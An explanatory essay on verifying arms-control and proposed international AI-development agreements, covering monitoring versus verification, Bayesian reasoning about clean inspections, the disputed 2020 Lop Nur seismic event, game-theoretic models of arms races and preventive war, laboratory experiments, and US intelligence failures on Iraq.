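# Verification in arms control and AI agreements: why compliance that cannot be proved breeds distrust

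## What does verifying an agreement involve, and why is it hard to prove a negative?

In arms control, states agree to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, or certain ways of developing and testing them. Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed eight agreements on nuclear forces with the Soviet Union and then Russia, and most countries have joined wider treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. No court or police force can make a great power keep these agreements. Each party has reason to comply only while it believes the others are complying, so many of these treaties come with some way to check.

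Researchers now ask whether similar arrangements could support limits on advanced artificial intelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules. They argue that governments cannot rely on goodwill in AI agreements, because some parties may see a strategic benefit in cheating.

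Checking compliance is easiest when there is a violation to find. An inspector who finds a forbidden missile in a shed has more or less proved that the country broke the treaty. If there is no missile, the inspector has learned only that this shed didn't hold one during the visit, while the treaty covers the whole country all year round.

### From data to accusation

Monitoring and verification have separate meanings in this field, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the arms control specialist Edward Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement. Verification is the judgement political leaders make about whether a party is keeping that obligation.

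The data come from declarations, national technical means and on-site inspections. A declaration is a state's own account of what it has. For example, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that owns chemical weapons declares them to the organisation in charge of the treaty, and may ask it to keep the declaration confidential. National technical means are the satellites, seismometers and other sensors that a state uses without the other side's cooperation. The United States used them in the early 1980s to spot a large Soviet radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility by outsiders, and it needs the host's consent. According to CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, American and Chinese officials talked informally in 2026 about visits to each other's nuclear laboratories.

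Verification also has to work fast enough to prevent breakout, which is a rapid move, open or secret, from compliance to a usable prohibited capability. Ifft writes that diplomats worry a state could build up a lawful civilian nuclear industry, withdraw from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then rapidly develop weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives an equivalent for AI, in which monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it, too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

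Inspectors usually do not decide whether the data show a violation. Ifft explains that they may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep their visits from turning into confrontations and partly because the judgement may need evidence from elsewhere. The United States similarly separates monitoring from verification. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the intelligence agencies write a monitoring assessment of a new treaty for the Senate, and the State Department writes the verification assessment. The American treaties with Moscow have no independent arbiter. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) call compliance assessments "almost always a matter of judgment" and stress that each government analyses the data and reaches its own verdict, then takes any complaint to a joint commission.

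Disputes over compliance are often about the facts, though they can also be about the wording of the treaty. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), the political scientist Barry O'Neill compared twelve violations or likely violations that the Reagan administration alleged against the Soviet Union in 1987 with the rebuttals of an American pro-arms-control group. Six of the disagreements were about facts, such as whether underground tests had exceeded a size limit. Two were about the meaning of treaty language, and two were about both.

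Krasnoyarsk was the only one of the twelve cases in which both American camps saw a clear violation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar broke that rule. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only later. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the violation mattered militarily, because the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. Washington still pressed the matter hard. The Reagan administration had just announced a missile defence programme that was incompatible with the treaty, and a Soviet violation gave it an answer to its critics.

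After a government estimates how likely a violation is, it still has to decide whether to accuse its partner. O'Neill says it should do so when the expected loss from keeping quiet about a real violation is greater than the expected loss from accusing an innocent partner. If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a missed violation, the government should stay silent until it is more than 80% sure. If a missed violation would do more harm by the same ratio, 20% is enough. Two governments can therefore agree on how likely a violation is and still disagree about whether to make a public accusation.

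### A faint signal from Lop Nur

On 22 June 2020, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a tremor of about magnitude 2.75 from a source some 450 miles away, near China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. In February 2026, the American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on the day of the tremor (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

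The recording is the monitoring part of the process, and experts interpreted it differently. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian foundation NORSAR, agreed that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

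The treaty's monitoring network could not determine whether a nuclear test had taken place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO (2026), confirmed two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, both far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can identify a nuclear explosion. It had earlier reported no event that day consistent with a nuclear test. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives three possible explanations for such a report: a test was below the threshold, the analysts missed it, or there was no test.

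Detecting nothing is therefore weaker evidence of compliance when a test would have been harder to detect. The network has a good record above the threshold, and it detected all six tests that North Korea declared (CTBTO, 2026). But a state can try to hide a test by keeping its signal below the threshold. DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. According to a 2012 US National Academies study cited by Liang, decoupling can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller in rock, the kind of ground in which China tested at Lop Nur, so a 400-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The same study warned that a state could not be sure in advance how much the cavity would muffle the shock.

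Detectors are also improving. Two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, argued in 2020 that comparison with recordings of old tests at the same site could reveal new tests of a few tonnes or less. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

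### What a clean inspection is worth

How much a clean report should reassure depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a violation, if there is one, produces evidence that somebody notices. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, relates the two, and O'Neill applies it to verification. The rule is simplest when written in odds, meaning the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none. For example, a 20% probability of a violation is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

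Odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the probability of seeing it if the other side is violating the agreement, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other side is complying. The verification system determines this ratio. The observer's prior odds of a violation come from everything else they believe about the other side, including its aims and politics.

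If an inspection never raises a false alarm, a state that complies will always get a clean report, so the bottom of the ratio is 1. A state that cheats will get a clean report only if the inspectors miss the violation, so the top is 1 minus the detection probability. An observer who starts with a 20% suspicion, or odds of 0.25, multiplies those odds by the ratio after a clean report. With a detection probability of 10%, the odds fall to 0.225 and the suspicion to about 18%. With 50%, the suspicion falls to 11%, and with 90%, to 2.4%. Harold Brown, then the US secretary of defence, said in 1979 that American intelligence used "high confidence" to mean a detection probability of 90% or more, and "low" confidence to mean one between 10% and 50%. On this arithmetic, a clean report in the "low" band removes less than half of a 20% suspicion.

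A positive finding does not have this weakness. If false alarms never happen, one discovery raises the suspicion to 100%, even if the inspectors had only a one-in-ten chance of making it. Real systems do give false alarms, and O'Neill complains that a single figure for detection ignores them, since an agency could score a perfect detection rate by reporting a violation in every case. But with a modest rate of false alarms, a positive finding still shifts suspicion more than a clean report does. If inspectors catch half of all violations and raise a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases, an alarm raises a 20% suspicion to 71%, while a clean report lowers it to about 12%.

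Five clean inspections, each with an even chance of catching a cheat, would bring the 20% down to under 1% if the inspections were independent, but often they aren't. If the state keeps its forbidden work in a place the inspectors never enter, the fifth visit to the declared sites will miss it just as the first did. Ifft notes that inspectors may have missed the relevant sites, gone at the wrong time or failed to interview the right people. Arms Control Today reports a similar complaint from two American officials, DeSutter and Ford, who held that inspection data cover only certain places and times and that governments trust the data too much.

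The value of a clean report thus depends on the detection probability for the whole country, which nobody can measure directly. Inspectors may have a 90% chance of finding any violation in a building they enter. But if there is only a 50% chance that a cheat would use one of those buildings, the detection probability is 45%, and a clean report lowers the suspicion of cheating only from 20% to 12%.

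Observers also differ in where they start. Suppose one puts the chance of cheating at 5% before the inspection, another at 20% and a third at 60%. Here is what each should believe after the same clean report, again without false alarms:

| Detection probability | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 43% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 13% |

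In the middle row, one observer has almost no worry left, while another still thinks cheating is nearly as likely as not. Neither has made a mistake or ignored the report. O'Neill insists that the influence of earlier beliefs need not be prejudice, since they may rest on real experience of the other side. Earlier beliefs may also be having an influence in the Lop Nur case. The State Department had already written in 2019 that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", so its officials were not neutral when they interpreted the faint signal, but that does not make their interpretation wrong.

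People can also disagree about how likely cheating is before they weigh the evidence. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Sceptics said that the sea there was too rough for anyone to choose it for a test. But O'Neill points out that a state hoping to escape accusation might choose an unlikely site. Inspection also affects these starting beliefs, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. O'Neill uses this effect to show that a better verification system sometimes produces more ambiguous evidence.

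### Conduct, activity and intention

Doubt about compliance can concern what a state did, what it is doing or what it intends to do. The dispute over Lop Nur in 2020 concerns past conduct, and most of the evidence that will ever exist about that morning is already on file. The test-ban treaty provides further ways to settle disputed claims, but the CTBTO can use them only once the treaty enters into force, and nine required ratifications are still missing.

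Present activity is easier to monitor, but the monitoring has to be continuous because a clean result today doesn't show compliance tomorrow. In AI, for example, verifiers may need to check whether a data centre is training a model with more computation than an agreement allows. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator could keep a record of what the chips have done, let outsiders check it, and show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This can work only for data centres the outsiders know about.

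Even if everyone agreed on all the facts about Iran's nuclear programme, Ifft observes, Iran's intentions would still be central to the dispute. The test-ban treaty does not cover intentions. It prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, and even clear signs of preparation do not entitle other members to request an inspection. The United States wanted it that way because a state might prepare in order to be ready to withdraw lawfully. DiNanno also charges that China is preparing tests in the range of hundreds of tonnes, but preparations alone would not breach the treaty. Satellite images show new drilling at Lop Nur, but they cannot show what China has decided to do with the shafts.

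Capability is also a poor guide, especially with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons, as Ifft remarks, but hardly any should be suspected for that reason. At best, inspections can show what a country has done and is doing now, not what its current or future government might decide to do later.

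People who design verification systems have long accepted this. The preface to a book on verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states that "total certainty is unobtainable". *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) describes the elaborate rules of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers, as a way to build confidence in compliance. Daley says of AI agreements, "We will not prove the negative."

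Under Bayes' rule, a clean report lowers suspicion, even if only from 20% to 18%, and an observer left with 2.4% is very far from believing the worst. The rule alone therefore does not support the much stronger conclusion many people draw, that doubt nobody can remove leads the parties to assume the worst about each other. That conclusion holds only if the stakes are so high that a government arms against a danger it thinks unlikely, or if something other than the clean report, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, raises suspicion.

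## When is it rational to prepare for the worst?

People who buy fire insurance don't expect their house to burn down. They pay a small premium because a fire would ruin them, and a government that doubts a rival's compliance can reason in the same way. Suppose that preparing for the rival to cheat costs c and that, if the rival does cheat, being ready saves the government a loss of L. The government pays c whatever the rival does, but it saves L only if the rival cheats. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when

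Probability of cheating > c / L

If preparing costs one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is rational whenever the chance of cheating is above 5%. The observer whose suspicion fell from 20% to 11% after a clean report from inspectors who catch half of all violations should therefore still prepare, despite thinking the odds are eight to one that the other side is complying. A government that was certain the other side was cheating would also prepare, so an outsider who sees only the preparations cannot tell whether the government believes the worst.

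Better inspections change what the government does only if they bring its suspicion below the threshold. If its suspicion starts at 20%, it can stand down after a clean report only if the inspectors catch at least about 79% of violations. If its suspicion starts at 60%, they would need to catch more than 96%.

Strictly, L is only the part of the loss that preparation prevents. If preparing would halve the damage, the threshold doubles to 10%, and a suspicion of 11% barely exceeds it. Governments can also prepare by degrees. Keeping a team of weapons designers together costs far less than building an arsenal, so the same level of suspicion may justify keeping the team but not building the arsenal.

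L is also usually a guess, and anyone who guesses high enough can justify almost any preparation. The Yale political scientists Debs and Monteiro describe an extreme case, the "one percent doctrine" attributed to US vice president Dick Cheney. It holds that the United States should treat unlikely but very damaging events as if they were certain. By the threshold rule, a 1% risk justifies preparing only if the preparation would prevent a loss more than a hundred times its cost.

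The rule takes the probability of cheating as given. But the rival is making the same calculation, and its decision depends on what it expects this government to do.

### How fear spreads

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's defensive measures make others less secure and lead them to arm. Robert Jervis developed the idea in the 1970s and compared it to a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone. Each state would most like nobody to arm, but would rather arm than be the only one without new weapons. If each government knows the other has these preferences, it is hard to see why they would end up in an arms race. Jervis thought part of the explanation was irrationality, because leaders do not understand the spiral they are in.

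*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even very slight doubt can lead perfectly rational governments to prepare for the worst. In its model, two states decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons, so neither can see the other's choice first. Two parties to an agreement with no verification are in the same position. Each state knows how large the financial, political and moral drawbacks of arming are for itself, but not for the other.

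Suppose a state that falls behind loses 10, and a state that arms alone gains 0.5 before paying for its weapons. A state's results are then as follows.

| | The other side refrains | The other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| This side refrains | 0 | −10 |
| This side arms | 0.5 − its cost | −its cost |

Suppose also that the cost of arming is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9. A state with a cost below 0.5 will arm whatever it expects its rival to do, because it gains from arming even if the rival refrains. Only about 6% of states have costs this low. The other 94% would refrain if they were sure their rival would too.

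But they are not sure. If there is a 6% chance that the other side arms, then arming is worth 0.5 in the likely case and 10 in the unlikely one, or 1.03 on average. A state with a cost of 0.8, which would happily have left a peaceful rival alone, should therefore arm. So should every other state with a cost below 1.03, and the share of states that arm rises to 11%. Now the danger is 11%, which makes arming worth 1.58, and still more states should arm. If the cutoff is the highest cost at which a state arms, each step of the reasoning changes it like this:

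New cutoff = 0.5 + 9.5 × (old cutoff / 9)

| Step | States arm if their cost is below | Share that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 18% |
| 6 | 3.45 | 38% |
| 9 | 5.64 | 63% |
| 12 | 8.22 | 91% |
| 13 | 9 | 100% |

Each government reasons through all these steps before anyone has bought a weapon. A state with a cost of 8 would arm only if it thought the other side was at least 79% likely to arm. It arms because this reasoning leads it to conclude, correctly, that the other side is certain to arm. Yet in 89% of pairs, neither state would have armed against a rival it trusted.

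If the loss from falling behind is 5 instead of 10, the contagion stops almost at once. Each new cutoff is 0.5 plus half the previous one, so the cutoff settles at 1 and only 11% of states arm. Each extra percentage point of states that arm leads only another half a point to arm, compared with slightly more than one point when the loss is 10. This version falls outside Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which every state would arm if it were sure that the other side was arming. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) allows for states that would rather fall behind than pay for weapons, as 44% of states would in this example, and its formula gives the same 11%.

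Between these two cases, a small increase in the stakes can greatly change how many states arm. When the loss rises from 8 to 9, the share of states that arm rises from a third to 100%.

Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is a general test for whether the contagion reaches everyone. Everyone arms if, at every level of the cost of arming, the share of states with lower costs multiplied by the loss from falling behind is at least as large as the cost itself. The condition fails when states that can arm at low cost are rare, because a state with higher costs then has little reason to worry about meeting one. It also fails when each side has a fairly good idea of the other's costs, so the contagion requires a lot of uncertainty about the rival's exact costs, even though both sides know that the rival is very probably peaceful.

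The spiral also requires uncertainty on both sides, so it could not sustain itself if one state's cost of arming became public knowledge. In the example, 89% of states have a cost above 1.03. If such a state could prove this, an outcome would become possible in which it and 94% of its possible rivals refrain from arming. This is encouraging, because openness by one side could be enough. But the state would have to prove how its government weighs arming against its other aims, which physical inspections cannot reveal.

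### Can a mere promise help?

Baliga and Sjöström treat arms control treaties as cheap talk, meaning messages that any state can send without penalty and that bind nobody. One reason to doubt that such messages help is that every state, whatever its plans, wants the other side to refrain from arming, so every state should send the most reassuring message and nobody should believe it.

One way around this is for each side to send either a conciliatory or an aggressive message before choosing whether to arm. States that can arm very cheaply ("very tough") and states with high costs ("normal") both send the conciliatory message, while the states in between ("fairly tough") send the aggressive one. If both messages are aggressive, neither side arms, because each now knows that the other is not very tough. If one message is aggressive and the other conciliatory, both sides arm. If both are conciliatory,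 the normal states refrain and the very tough ones arm.

Fairly tough states choose to sound aggressive because they care most about doing the same as the other side, and after sending an aggressive message they know what the other side will do. Very tough states will arm regardless, so they do not need this certainty and do best by passing for peaceful states. For normal states, an aggressive message would only mean more arms races. Baliga and Sjöström give Germany as a historical example of a state that sounded peaceful and armed anyway. In 1935 it agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, though Hitler had no intention of keeping his treaties.

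In the example with a loss of 10, the conditions can be met if 26% of states are very tough, 13% are fairly tough and 61% are normal. Both sides then refrain from arming in about 39% of pairs, whereas without talk they never do. Even after hearing a conciliatory message, a normal state faces a 30% chance that the other side is arming. It refrains because, as in the threshold rule, its costs are too high for arming to be worthwhile at that risk. If the gain from arming alone falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so that fewer than 1% of states would arm regardless, both sides can refrain in about two-thirds of pairs. As the gain approaches zero, the chance of avoiding an arms race approaches 100%.

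Talk may still fail, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages and arm. It also achieves nothing if each side wants to arm whatever the other does. And it cannot fix a faulty warning system, the problem in an earlier model by Thomas Schelling, where each side fears that a false alarm will lead the other to attack.

### The fear of starting a race

In the one-off game, a state that arms need not worry about how the other side will react. Balsgaard repeats the game indefinitely, so the other side's reaction gives each state a reason not to arm. Each state refrains from arming as long as the other has never armed. Once either arms, both arm permanently, except for states that would rather fall behind than pay for weapons.

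In the example with a loss of 5, if each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the share of states that arm at the start falls from 11% to about 3%. This is lower than the 6% that would gain from arming alone, because some aggressive states now decide that a brief advantage is not worth an endless arms race.

Retaliation also reverses the effect of pacifism. Suppose that the loss from falling behind drops from 5 to 4, so that the share of states that would never arm rises from 44% to 56%. In the one-off game this is reassuring, so the share that arm falls from 11% to 9%. In the repeated game that share rises from 3.0% to 3.6%, because an aggressor is less likely to face retaliation. Balsgaard concludes that a state without nuclear weapons should make its restraint conditional on that of others.

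He also offers the model as an explanation for why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but in 2015 there were nine. His explanation is plausible, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic politics and the psychology of leaders could also explain the low number, and the number alone is not enough evidence to choose between them.

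Balsgaard's model depends on each side seeing whether the other has armed. A state that could arm in secret would provoke nobody, at least until it was ready, so it would have much less reason to hold back. The fear of starting an arms race therefore restrains a state only to the extent that others are likely to notice it arming.

In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), how much a state can build unnoticed also matters, and an arms race can end on its own. Two states build weapons one unit at a time, and either can attack once it has a large enough advantage. They stop building once neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender to win, one unit each is enough for stability. If the attacker needs 1.5 times as many, stability takes three units each, and if it needs 1.1 times as many, eleven each.

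Those figures assume that a state can get one unit ahead before the other reacts. If it could get two ahead, the same reasoning would raise the three units to five. More generally, Fearon finds that states arm more heavily when they are worse at monitoring breakout. In this model, poor monitoring leads both sides to pay for larger arsenals as a margin of safety, though not necessarily to war or an endless arms race.

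### Attacking before the rival is ready

A government can also respond to a feared weapons programme with a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In Debs and Monteiro's 2014 theory of such wars, a weaker state decides whether to invest in nuclear weapons, which take time to build, and a stronger state can attack before they are ready. If the stronger state is certain to notice any attempt, the weaker state believes its threat to attack and does not invest, so there is no war. This holds however much the weapons would have changed the balance of power.

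The threat of attack works less well if the weaker state can hide its programme. The weaker state may risk pursuing it in secret, and the stronger state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that war becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the cost of a war.

They also find, disturbingly, that more effective attacks are more likely to be mistaken. In a simplified example, suppose the stronger state loses 2 by going to war but always prevents a loss of 10 if the weaker state is arming. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of arming is above 20%. If the weaker state armed more often than that, the stronger one would always attack, so arming would be pointless. If it armed less often, the stronger one would never attack, so arming would be safe. The only stable outcome is that the weaker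 state arms 20% of the time and the stronger one attacks some of the time. Four out of five of those attacks are mistaken because there is nothing to destroy.

If the attack works only half the time, it prevents an average loss of 5, so it is worthwhile only when suspicion exceeds 40%, and three attacks in five are mistaken. A more effective attack is worth launching on a weaker suspicion, and weaker suspicions are more often wrong. A more effective attack also deters more states from arming, so fewer of the suspects are guilty. A less damaging war has the same effect.

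Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and did not attack North Korea. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but it could have done far more damage in a war than Iraq. They think the theory can explain the decision to invade Iraq without assuming that either side was irrational.

The political scientist David Lake replied on The Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, that the model was a useful addition to the theory of war but left out too much of what had happened. He objected that the model depends on uncertainty, and there was hardly any in Washington, where everyone in the administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had also deliberately obscured what he was doing, rather than trying and failing to prove that he had no such program. In Lake's view,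 he did so because he also wanted to deter Iran and opponents at home. Lake added that the administration had grossly misjudged the war's cost and effectiveness, which a rational decision depends on.

Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so this could not have been the fundamental cause of the war. The two sides disagree about what the American administration believed. Debs and Monteiro describe an administration that acted on a low probability because the stakes had risen after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If Lake is right that the administration was already convinced, its suspicion would have exceeded almost any threshold, and the invasion is a poor test of whether governments go to war on weak suspicions.

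Lake's point about costs is a problem for the threshold rule in general. A government that expects a war to cost a third of what it really will also sets its threshold at a third of the correct level, so it can follow the rule perfectly and still attack when it shouldn't. These models also take the quality of information as given, whereas Coe and Vaynman later let states choose how open to be.

### Experiments with fear and error

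Economists have tested some of this reasoning in the laboratory, where they can control who sees what. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 students in Australia play a game in pairs for thirteen rounds. In each of the first twelve rounds, both players earned a few dollars from a lottery, and each could buy a "rocket" for AU$1. A player could also strike for AU$1.50. If the attacker had more rockets, the strike wiped out the opponent's lottery earnings so far and 90% of the opponent's later ones. If both had the same number, the strike ruined both players, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker.

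Nobody could profit from a strike, because the attacker paid for it and took nothing. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of their partner, would never have bought a rocket. But when both players started level and could see each other's arsenals, they spent over AU$7 each on rockets on average, and one of them struck in 13 of 29 pairs. In 17 of the 29 pairs, one player got ahead at some point, and nine of the players who got ahead struck immediately.

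In another version of the game, the researchers hid each player's arsenal from the other. Strikes fell to 3 of 29 pairs, and one of the three attackers later said the strike had been a mistake. But players still prepared for the worst, spending about as much on rockets (AU$7.60 per player, compared with AU$7.22).

This result is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's theory, in which secrecy leads to war, because the attackers face different risks. A player who struck at a hidden arsenal might have fewer rockets than the other and destroy only their own earnings. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, the stronger state expects to win and fears only how strong the weaker one may become. Secrecy may therefore protect a state that could already be strong, but endanger one that everybody believes is still weak. The players had also made no agreement to limit their rockets, so they could not suspect each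 other of breaking one.

The balance of power also made a large difference. When one player started half a rocket ahead and arsenals were visible, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. In a further version, players in this unequal position could bargain each round over how to split AU$7. If they agreed, they received their shares instead of their lottery earnings, and a strike ended the bargaining. Strikes fell to 7 of 26 pairs. Abbink and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment without rockets, fear led up to 80% of players to strike even though they gained no money from striking.

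Other experiments are closer to the problem of doubtful compliance, because players can cooperate over many rounds but sometimes get misleading evidence about each other. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people in Massachusetts play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could keep 2 points or give them up to provide the other with a larger benefit. Both did better if both gave up the points, but each had an incentive to keep them. Each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

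In most of the sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players saw their partner's final move but not the intended one. A player who always tried to cooperate would therefore appear to cheat about once in an average game, and the partner couldn't tell whether it was an accident.

Most players did not assume the worst. Where the benefits were high enough to make lasting cooperation possible, they kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Players were thus more tolerant when the evidence against their partner was weaker. Players using the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, and tolerant strategies scored well. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful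 repetition of the experiment.

Frequent errors still reduced cooperation, though rare ones did no visible harm. In the sessions with the highest benefits, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. Many players also defected in every round, even though this earned them little against partners willing to cooperate. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players had not yet learned how most others behaved.

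Noise also reduced cooperation in a later experiment, *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022), where random changes to players' earnings made it harder to infer what the other had done. But suspicion may be only part of the reason. *The speed of learning in noisy games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth) describes an experiment that also made earnings random but let players see all of each other's past moves. Players still cooperated less, apparently because they found it harder to learn that cooperating paid.

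The tolerance that Fudenberg and colleagues found also carried little risk. A player who trusted the wrong partner for one round lost 2 points, worth about seven American cents, and could stop cooperating in the next. In the rocket game, the same mistake could lose a player nearly everything in a single round, with no way to recover or retaliate. By the threshold rule, a suspicion worth ignoring in the first game can therefore be a good reason to arm in the second.

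## Have governments in fact assumed the worst?

American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons twice, in opposite directions. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme to build one. In October 2002 they thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, held biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical ones. President George W. Bush set up the WMD Commission to explain the second mistake. According to its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), the first mistake helped to cause the second.

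### Iraq's hidden programme and its missing weapons

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor complex near Baghdad. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) describes how Saddam Hussein responded by putting more resources into the nuclear programme and hiding it better. He told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, missed the programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later became its director, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". Israel's intelligence service first heard of the secret enrichment work in 1989.

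The Gulf War of 1991 wrecked much of the programme, and outsiders learned only afterwards how close Iraq had come to a bomb. The UN Security Council then banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and tied the lifting of economic sanctions to disarmament. As the Arms Control Association explains, the council put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq therefore had a legal duty to prove that it had no banned weapons left. It had to declare everything, while the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, checked the declarations.

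Iraq at first made it almost impossible to prove that it had disarmed. Saddam ordered his officials to destroy the forbidden stocks and cover up the programmes behind them. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons work, persuaded him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons, along with much of the evidence that they had existed. An inspector who later found an empty bunker could not tell whether Iraq had destroyed the contents or moved them.

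Some of the suspicion was justified. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the accompanying findings on each type of weapon that Iraq had kept some missile equipment hidden until late 1991. The group also found that Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant disguised as a civilian one, from 1992 to 1994, and gave up its biological programme only in 1995 or 1996.

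After Kamil defected in August 1995, Saddam ordered officials to cooperate because he had to assume that Kamil would reveal everything. Iraq made many new admissions, including that it had hidden Scud-type missiles, which it said it had destroyed by late 1991. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign that the claim of destruction was false, but the UN could not verify it at the time. The UN trusted Iraq's statements less and inspected more intrusively.

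Inspectors learned from admissions like these about Iraq's weapons, but also that Iraq had been fooling them until then. This made the next clean report less reassuring. If an observer thinks there is a 60% chance of a violation and believes inspectors catch half of all violations, a clean report lowers that chance to 43%. If a defector's story has convinced the observer that inspectors catch only one in ten, the same report lowers it only to 57%.

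Even so, American analysts did not at first assume the worst about Iraq's nuclear programme. Through the mid-1990s they thought Iraq wanted to rebuild it but had not yet started. In October 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that the work had begun, and could not say whether the five to seven years had already started.

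Inspections stopped in 1998, when Iraq ended its cooperation and the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Inspectors did not return for nearly four years, and American analysts had little new information in the meantime. They suspected hidden weapons because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden programmes and failed to account for old stocks. The WMD Commission considers that suspicion reasonable, but criticises how the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

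The clearest example is Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American agencies concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. By Bayes' rule, a denial should not change suspicion if innocent and guilty states are equally likely to make it. The match with the rockets should have reduced suspicion. Instead, the analysts treated even contradictory facts as support for the centrifuge theory, which made it almost impossible to disprove.

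Bad sources also seemed to confirm what analysts already believed. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily intelligence briefings added to the problem, because repeated reports on one subject look like growing confirmation even if they all come from the same source. Like repeated inspections of the same buildings, the reports provided much less evidence than their number suggested.

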